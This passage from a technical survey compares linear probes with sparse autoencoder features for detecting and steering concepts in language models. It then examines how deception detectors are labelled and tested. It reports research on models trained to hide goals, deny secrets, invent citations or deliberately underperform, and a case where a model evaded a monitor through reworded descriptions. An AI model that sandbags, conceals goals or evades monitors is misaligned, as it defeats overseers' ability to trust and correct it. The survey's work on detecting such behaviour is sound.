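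The tool also has to cover the right layer. In the Haiku experiment, autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions of specific biases, but the reward-system idea appeared only in descriptions from just before the midpoint. If nobody has released a tool for a group's model and layer, the group has to pay *F* itself. At the prices assumed here, an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model costs about $30 in compute, and a one-layer SAE costs about $190. A group studying a closed model can't build a dictionary or a probe because it can't obtain the activations.

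## Direct comparisons on the same task

The break-even formula assumes that a probe and a dictionary feature answer a question equally well. Researchers have tested this by comparing the two on the same model, concepts and examples, and the probe did better in most tests.

### Five hundred concepts from a dictionary's own labels

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with SAEs from the first Gemma Scope. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels that language models had written for the SAE's features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. This should have helped the SAEs.

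GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and Gemma's ordinary answers to other prompts served as texts without it. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples were harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the team pushed the model's activations along each method's direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

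3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers for a selection of the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
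| Prompting a language model | a description of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | a dictionary and labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | labelled examples | 0.914 | – |
| Contrastive reading with random pairs | unlabelled examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | a dictionary with labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | examples with the concept | – | 0.615 |

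Using the training examples instead of the labels to choose the SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed 90% of the gap to the difference in means. This suggests that the dictionary usually had a usable feature, but it was hard to find. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss abstract concepts. But a researcher who has labelled examples doesn't need the dictionary, as with the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B.

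The detection task was also fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the trained methods may have scored higher partly by detecting which model wrote each text. Results could differ for a concept like deception, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

Contrastive reading did badly, but Wu and colleagues paired activations at random instead of using matched texts, so this was a weak test of the method Zou and colleagues proposed.

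Prompting steered the models best, as one might expect, since developers train them to follow prompts. The linear probe steered worse than the SAEs even though it was among the best detectors. Zou and colleagues had found the same gap between detection and steering with their utility directions. Choosing an SAE feature that was better at detection didn't improve steering.

### Probes under difficult conditions

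An SAE loses some of the activation's information, so a probe trained on its features is unlikely to beat a probe trained on the raw activation when good data are plentiful. Any advantage should appear when data are scarce or misleading. If features correspond to real concepts, restricting a probe to a few of them might stop it from fitting accidental patterns in the training set.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The questions ranged from whether an athlete plays basketball to whether one sentence follows from another. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the last token's activation at one layer. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to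 them. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers.

With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. To guard against this, the team simulated a researcher who picks the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measures its AUROC on test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. Picking a method this way doesn't work when the validation data are unlike the test data, so in the tests with wrong labels or changed distributions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

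| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | picked for 14 of 113 datasets; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | up to half of the labels randomized | no better than logistic regression |
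| Changed distribution | eight datasets with, for example, translated texts or altered names | often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the failures with translated texts, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", is broader than what it detects.

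Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took the maximum of each feature over all the tokens in a text, and their baseline did the same with each number in the raw activation. This baseline is weak because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the approach on 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all the tokens. The figure fell to 8.7% once the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared when they found a stronger baseline.

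*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) describes the test closest to a real safety monitor. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training), and then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes on a few SAE features did worse, although the team had expected them to generalize better because they would be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations. The team described linear probes as "really good and cheap" and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority as a result.

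Ordinary probes don't always generalize this well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares probes on raw activations with SAE features at detecting whether a question is answerable. The probes did better on data like the training set, but on four datasets unlike it, both methods had very uneven results, with no clear winner. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a study in which suppressing SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code when few labelled examples were available.

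### Whether better features close the gap

Some of the SAEs' poor results in *AxBench* came from bad labels, so later researchers tried to choose features more carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B that fired often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others. They discarded features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum.

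On several forums, these features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on the 9B model and Wu and colleagues' SAE features scored under 0.2. Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler than the old labels. Most of the gain remained when Jørgensen and Hansen skipped the check on whether features influenced the output, so features that matched a tag usually affected the output too.

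This shows that dictionaries contain many features that are good for steering, but not that a researcher can find one for the concept she needs. Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts at random from the dictionary's labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the 50 topics that the dictionary matched best on each forum. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also depends on human tags, and it worked best with topics that had at least 50 tagged posts. For most forums, the whole experiment took up to 24 hours on a server with H100 chips.

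In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose features without labels by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Picking the features with the largest effects improved steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method.

The team also trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether dictionaries with more interpretable features were better for steering. They were slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.30 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). Among features selected for their large effects, the correlation was about zero. A feature that is easy to label therefore does not necessarily control the model's behaviour.

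Dictionaries themselves may also have improved since these comparisons. Researchers usually measure such progress with SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how far its scores can be trusted. The first check was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. As the SAE never changed, any variation in the scores was noise. If the standard deviation is *s*, then two single runs have to differ by about

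2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.9*s*

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

The most reliable test uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, and the smallest meaningful difference between scores on it is 0.004 to 0.008. That threshold is 0.016 for the score that measures how well automatic labels predict a feature's activity, and above 0.08 for some versions of two tests that delete features and measure the effect on a probe. At some settings, SAEs also scored lower on those two tests the longer they trained. Chanin recommends against using either test.

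Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design, with three random seeds each. The variants could be distinguished with any confidence on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed. A report that one new SAE design slightly outperforms another may therefore reflect only random variation between training runs. Noise of this size couldn't explain the 0.25 gap in detection scores between SAEs and the difference-in-means method in *AxBench*, although Chanin didn't audit that benchmark.

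Kantamneni and colleagues used their own datasets to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Progress in SAE design through December 2024 had done little to close the gap with ordinary probes.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Supporters of dictionaries can accept these results and still defend the method. In every experiment so far, somebody chose the concept in advance, so the results don't refute the earlier objection that probes don't help with concepts nobody has thought of.

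Kantamneni and colleagues ran a limited test of whether SAEs can reveal such concepts. They examined the SAE features that best predicted the labels in their datasets, looking for signs of faults in the data. They then checked whether an ordinary probe could have led them to the same faults.

One dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the team to discover that ChatGPT's texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Any probe on the last token could use that difference without learning anything about how people write. As a baseline, the team ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have given the same clue.

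The other case was CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature from a dictionary of a million often fired on sentences labeled grammatical that looked ungrammatical to the team. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with the dataset on 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the language models may have been wrong about some. Logistic regression also picked out mislabeled sentences, even though it had learned from those labels.

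Here the SAE did have an advantage on the sentences where the language models disagreed with CoLA's labels. The single feature was the most accurate on these, followed by a 128-feature SAE probe, and logistic regression was much less accurate than either. This is probably because the SAE had learned the feature without labels, so it hadn't learned their mistakes. But all three methods had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the feature must have done worse than the other two on the sentences where CoLA's labels were right.

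The baseline also had the benefit of hindsight, because in both cases the team went back to the ordinary probe only after noticing the fault through the SAE. Otherwise, they might not have thought to run a probe over millions of tokens. They also point out that a probe gives one overall direction, while SAE features can separate several independent influences on the same label. Tools for browsing these features already exist.

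However, finding a feature by browsing depends on accurate labels. The best feature for recognizing places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone browsing the labels for Italy would have missed it.

The experiment gives the discovery argument modest support, but it tested a narrower task than the argument covers. The team started from particular datasets and looked for features related to the labels. It is harder to find an unexpected concept in a model without knowing which texts to examine.

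### The price of a direction

*AxBench* provides enough information to compare the prices of the two approaches. Generating 144 examples for a concept costs about 0.8 cents, and Wu and colleagues found that fewer examples often work as well. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, training a 131,072-feature dictionary on one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 31 GPU-hours, or $94, and labeling the features automatically costs another $110 to $740. The total is between 0.16 and 0.64 cents per feature.

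A dictionary is therefore the cheaper way to get a direction if someone uses all of its features. For 100 concepts, however, examples would cost 80 cents and the dictionary at least $200. The dictionary would cost less only above about 26,000 concepts, and its detection would be less accurate. These figures leave out staff time and apply only to concepts for which a language model can write good examples. Examples of a model actually trying to deceive someone are much harder to obtain.

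Wu and colleagues reduced the work for each new concept even further, so that a researcher needs only to describe it. They produced examples for about 16,000 concepts, fitted a direction to each concept, and trained a language model to predict the direction from the concept's description. On concepts left out of its training, the predicted directions had AUROCs of 0.945 on the 2B model and 0.965 on the 9B model, compared with 0.965 and 0.966 for directions fitted to examples.

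A researcher still has to think of a concept before she can test for it. The average score in each of these experiments covers only a chosen list of concepts, so a method could miss every concept outside the list without lowering its score. In *AxBench* the list came from SAE labels, so the benchmark also leaves out whatever the SAE missed. The SAEs' poor results in these comparisons don't prove that their features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

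Researchers can measure coverage only if they know what there is to find. Chanin had a complete list for one set of SAEs, trained on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so it could represent at most a quarter of the true ones individually. Nobody has such a list for a real language model. The nearest substitute is a blind audit, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it.

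## Labels for concepts whose truth nobody can check

Fitting a probe takes seconds once the examples are labelled, so most of the work of building one is labelling. The amount of labelling work depends on how someone would find out the right answer.

For some concepts, the text alone is enough to determine the label. Anyone who knows French can tell whether a passage is in French, and in *AxBench* a language model wrote 144 examples of a concept for under a cent. Factual truth takes more effort to label, because somebody has to look up the answer or work it out. Intent to deceive is harder still, because a false statement reads the same whether the model is mistaken or lying. To label it, the researcher would already need to know the internal state she wanted the probe to reveal. The same problem applies to a model's beliefs about questions that no person can answer.

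Even labels for checkable facts can contain many errors. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, checked WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge often used in lie-detection experiments. A language model without refusal training flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong official answer, 8% as ambiguous and 2% as having no right answer. The model may have made mistakes, but manual spot checks found a similar error rate in the test.

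Some lies are easy to label because they contradict clear evidence earlier in the conversation, such as the output of a tool. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls these falsehoods contextual. It calls a falsehood introspective if labeling it requires knowledge of the particular model. For example, the statement "I have no hidden goal" could be a lie from one model and true from another.

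### How many labels a probe needs

Researchers need labels to train and test a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training set, FIBS, from contextual falsehoods because the same labels work for every model. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Many begin with a truthful or deceptive answer from an existing dataset, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a scripted yes or no. The text therefore determines the label. Checks with another language model suggested that fewer than 1% of the labels were wrong.

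The team trained probes on sets of 3,000 to 153,000 of these transcripts and tested them on agents secretly pursuing a side task. The probes were still improving at 153,000 transcripts. Each training set drew equally on all 28 families, so this result shows the effect of more examples, not more kinds of lie.

That is far more data than in the worked example. If the transcripts average 1,000 tokens, running an eight-billion-parameter model on 153,000 of them takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The one-layer SAE would then take nearly 40 times as much compute as the probe, rather than 28,000 times. A probe for a difficult concept can therefore lose most of its compute advantage over the SAE.

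The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In an analysis of 2,000 deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), far more than to the training data or the choice of layer. Picking the best single probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it by up to 0.108. That upper limit comes from choosing the matches after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that some of the gain is available when the type of deception is known in advance.

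Testing a probe requires labels even if training it doesn't. If a probe raises no false alarms on *n* honest answers, the researcher can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest answers with no false alarms. She also needs verified lies to measure how often the probe detects lying. If it catches 45 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 79% to 96%.

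### Instructions in place of labels

The most common substitute comes from contrastive reading, which uses the instruction to be honest or dishonest as the label. Zou and colleagues add that working without human labels avoids annotation bias, which they consider important for representations that go beyond human knowledge.

The best-known deception probe that uses instructions comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). According to Cooney and colleagues, the training data pair honest or deceptive system prompts with simple factual statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cut off the last five words of each statement and trained the probe on activations from the five tokens before the cut. The probe scores a new response by averaging over all the response's tokens. The threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary chatbot answers.

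The test sets were much more complicated than the training data. In one, a model playing a trading bot acts on an illegal tip and then has to report to its boss. Another involves role-play. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for this probe on new kinds of strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues cite a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses, while the described method uses each response's average score. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect how well the probe ranks responses, but the original threshold was too low, so it must have allowed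 more false alarms than intended.

A high AUROC can hide this kind of problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also reports scores above 0.96 on clean tests of Gemma 3 models, but the probes were very fragile when the distribution of texts changed.

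Telling the model which answer to give also makes it unclear what the probe has learned. Suppose the model is told to give the true answer in every training example, and does. Training a probe for truth and a probe for "the answer I was told to give" would then use the same labels and produce the same probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the two labels become opposites when the model is told to give a false answer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 as a truth detector on those examples would have an AUROC of 0.7 as a detector of the prescribed answer, so a low score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. In one of the paper's tests, two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples like those in training scored 0.080 and 0.986 on examples where the two labels conflicted.

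### Logical consistency in place of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without either labels or instructions. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes one version answered "Yes" and another answered "No". She runs the model on both and subtracts the average activation of each group, so that a probe can't just read the last word. She then trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimizing the average of

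[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second term is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

The team tested CCS on ten datasets, training it on about 600 questions from most of them. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Doing without labels therefore lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. CCS stayed accurate when the model's own answers became less reliable. When the team put wrong answers in the prompt of a model called UnifiedQA, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

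The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that truth isn't special under this loss. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question mentions an animal, and let *h* be 1 if a question has it and 0 if not. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has the loss

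[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

This probe satisfies the loss perfectly but carries no information about the answer. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. To test what training finds, the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts and ran them through Chinchilla. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

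A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods learned her opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have a similar problem, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

On ordinary prompts, the same methods did find the right answers. They seem to work when truth is the most prominent difference left between the two versions of a question, an assumption that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also identifies. Researchers can check this assumption against labels for film reviews, but not for questions beyond human knowledge, where CCS would be most useful.

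### What counts as an example of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They identify three problems with existing examples.

First, behaviour that looks planned may be a reflex. In one experiment, developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. The model might have planned this or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the model adapts as a planner would.

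Second, the model may be playing a part. MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a guard who has to conceal a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene from a story that described the guard's posture. An author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, so a detector that didn't flag this reply might be right.

Third, a prompt can change what the model believes. When a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, another developer's model, Gemini kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. The effect disappeared when the prompt instructed it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Gemini may therefore have believed it was Qwen in the first case, even though it identified itself correctly in other contexts.

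Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies work on strategic ones. They don't claim that such probes will fail. They think it may be easier to detect known falsehoods, which are more common than strategic deception, and Hollinsworth and colleagues later chose this target. This target excludes misleading statements that are literally true, and it still requires a way to establish what the model believes.

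### Models trained to keep a secret

Another substitute is to train a secret into a model, so the researchers know the right answer in advance. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. They trained one kind to act as if the user were a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, and others to invent citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics.

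To make each model, the team described the hidden behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions along with ordinary trivia, and had another model clean up the results. They then trained the model on those answers without the system prompt. They counted an answer as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise.

Cooney and colleagues also looked for the trained belief about the user's gender in tasks that didn't ask about it. Translating "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. On tasks like this, the models based on Qwen 3.6 used the trained gender 78% of the time. An earlier model trained to treat users as female still assumed they were male 23% of the time. The team found limited evidence of real beliefs in the seven existing families of such models that they surveyed.

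They compared three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, Did-You-Lie, is a probe that reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

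| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but the threshold set on ordinary chatbot answers made its classifications almost useless. Setting a better threshold would have required labelled examples from the new setting. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the team had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave the language model an advantage.

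Their results agree with earlier results on Liars' Bench, a test set of instructed and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues built in 2025. Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar's team found detectors like the first and third to be near chance in many settings. But the labels may explain some of those failures. One part of Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a WMDP question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. When software rechecked one model's answers, its results contradicted 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones.

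In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on eight kinds of model, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They asked each model about a hidden goal it had and about goals it didn't have, and tested whether a probe could distinguish the false denials from the true ones. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that did badly at mathematics.

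These probes had more varied training data and used six layers instead of one, which probably explains part of the improvement. The team also tried a method without labelled training data, in which they asked the model after each denial whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so on this test training on 163,016 labelled transcripts gave no advantage over asking a well-chosen question.

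Hollinsworth and colleagues offer evidence that, in that context, the mathematics model may not believe it has the hidden goal. When they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. If they are right, the probe scored poorly because the label was wrong. But without an independent way to check beliefs, it is hard to tell when a wrong label explains a probe's apparent failure.

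Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty is circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers need another way to establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can catch.

### Labels written by other models

Researchers can avoid some of this circularity if a second model can identify the correct answer and is unlikely to conceal it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. A Claude model labelled the answers, and the team kept only those it rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Dropping the ambiguous answers probably made the task easier. The approach also depends on a judge that can tell whether an answer is true,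 so it can't provide labels for beliefs that no available model can check.

A judge can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this useful for current models but incomplete, because the judge will label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention. A detector that recognized only written intentions would score perfectly on these labels. The problem grows if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

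### Whether dictionaries avoid the problem

An SAE trains without labels, which probably helped it on the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. But a feature called "deception" got that name because somebody read the texts on which it fires. Those texts might describe fraud, contain a lying character or mention the word. None of them shows whether the feature fires when the model itself is trying to deceive someone. Testing that requires verified examples of deception.

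A dictionary of features might reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a researcher has ten verified lies and ten honest answers. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 numbers can almost always fit any labelling of 20 examples perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe detects lying. A single feature has no weights to adjust, and if it is unrelated to lying and ranks the examples at random, its chance of ranking all ten lies highest is 1 in 184,756. A perfect ranking would therefore be strong evidence for a feature she had chosen in advance. If she searched all 131,072 features, she would expect about 0.7 of them to rank the lies perfectly by chance, but with 20 examples of each kind the expected number falls to about one millionth.

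In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes had no meaningful advantage when data was scarce. There may also be no single deception feature, since Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. If all the verified lies involve role-play, a role-play feature will pass the test as easily as a deception feature, however many examples there are.

Cooney and colleagues list SAE features as a possible source of evidence about a model's beliefs, because using them doesn't depend on the model expressing those beliefs in its behaviour. They add that it is hard to get evidence of this kind that is reliable and general enough. So for a concept like deception, dictionary learning mostly moves the need for labels from training to testing.

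Circuit studies might supply some of the missing labels. If an attribution graph showed that a model had worked out the right answer and then suppressed it in favour of a wrong one, this would be good evidence of a knowing falsehood. The features involved might represent things such as city names, which researchers can check against text. Each graph that gives satisfying insight takes about twelve hours by the earlier estimate, so a hundred such labels would take at least 1,200 hours, and they would still not show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

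## Whether larger models are easier or harder to interpret

The earlier compute estimates assumed that, in a larger model, a probe needs no more examples and a dictionary needs no more features per activation dimension. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how a model's representations of concepts change as it grows. If a larger model represents honesty more clearly, a probe might need fewer examples. If it spreads honesty over more directions, or mixes it with more concepts, both top-down and bottom-up interpretability need more compute.

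### What might change with size

Optimists expect larger models to be easier to interpret because they learn better concepts. A small model that can't represent whether a statement is true may instead represent something related, such as whether the words often occur together, and a probe trained on one topic will then fail on another. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give them more room to represent concepts separately. Pessimists expect larger models to be harder to interpret because they will use that room for more concepts, including some that people don't have, and will involve more components in each computation.

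Superposition makes part of this disagreement precise. Suppose a model has *n* features, each with its own direction *vᵢ* of length 1 in a *d*-dimensional activation, and that *k* of them are active on a token, each with a strength of about 1. Reading feature *i* gives

*h·vᵢ* = *fᵢ* + Σ *fⱼ* (*vⱼ·vᵢ*),

where the sum runs over the other active features and represents interference from them. If the directions are random, each overlap *vⱼ·vᵢ* is typically about 1/√*d* in size. The overlaps partly cancel, so the total interference is about √(*k*/*d*). With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.16. Making the activations four times as long halves it, unless the number of active features grows too.

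The total number of features, *n*, doesn't appear in this estimate, but it determines how large a dictionary has to be to list them all. A larger model could therefore have ten times as many features, making a complete dictionary harder to build, and still let a probe read each feature more cleanly. The estimate is only a rough guide, because training may give related concepts overlapping directions.

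evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described a conjecture by Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, that combines the two predictions. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are hard, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper until they reach about human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people. The example in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* comes from vision, where Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.

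A later discussion thread, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, asked whether the dip also occurs in language models. Olah replied that he had drawn the curve from a vague intuition for a talk in about 2017, and that his observations weren't systematic. He added that the pattern might instead have arisen because the harder-to-interpret models had overfitted their training data, or because the later ones had less superposition. He thought superposition was the main influence in language models.

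Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected in the same thread that tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret, while tiny image models are not. The person who started the thread wondered whether all current language models might still be in the size range where interpretability falls as models grow. That would reconcile the conjecture with Nanda's objection, but it would also make the conjecture hard to test, since any decline with size would fit it until somebody found larger models that were easier to interpret.

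### Reading a chosen concept

The clearest early evidence that larger models are easier to interpret came from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The paper examined how activations in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters separated true statements from false ones, using simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 7-billion model, statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, a single direction separated true from false for both kinds of statement.

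In the two larger models, probes trained on these number comparisons also classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. This held for each of three methods Marks and Tegmark used to fit the probes.

The team then added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements, to test whether the model would label them true. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Averaged over four training sets, the effect of logistic regression directions rose from 0.20 in the 13-billion-parameter model to 0.58 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The effect of difference-in-means directions barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.68. The choice of method therefore mattered much less in the larger model. The result covers only one model family. It also covers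 only uncontroversial facts, so the directions might represent something like "commonly believed" rather than "true".

Zou and colleagues published scores for the same three sizes. A larger model contains more factual knowledge, so a higher score alone doesn't show that its concepts are easier to read. Comparing the reading with the same model's answers to the questions is more useful. The table shows average accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on five other question-answering tests.

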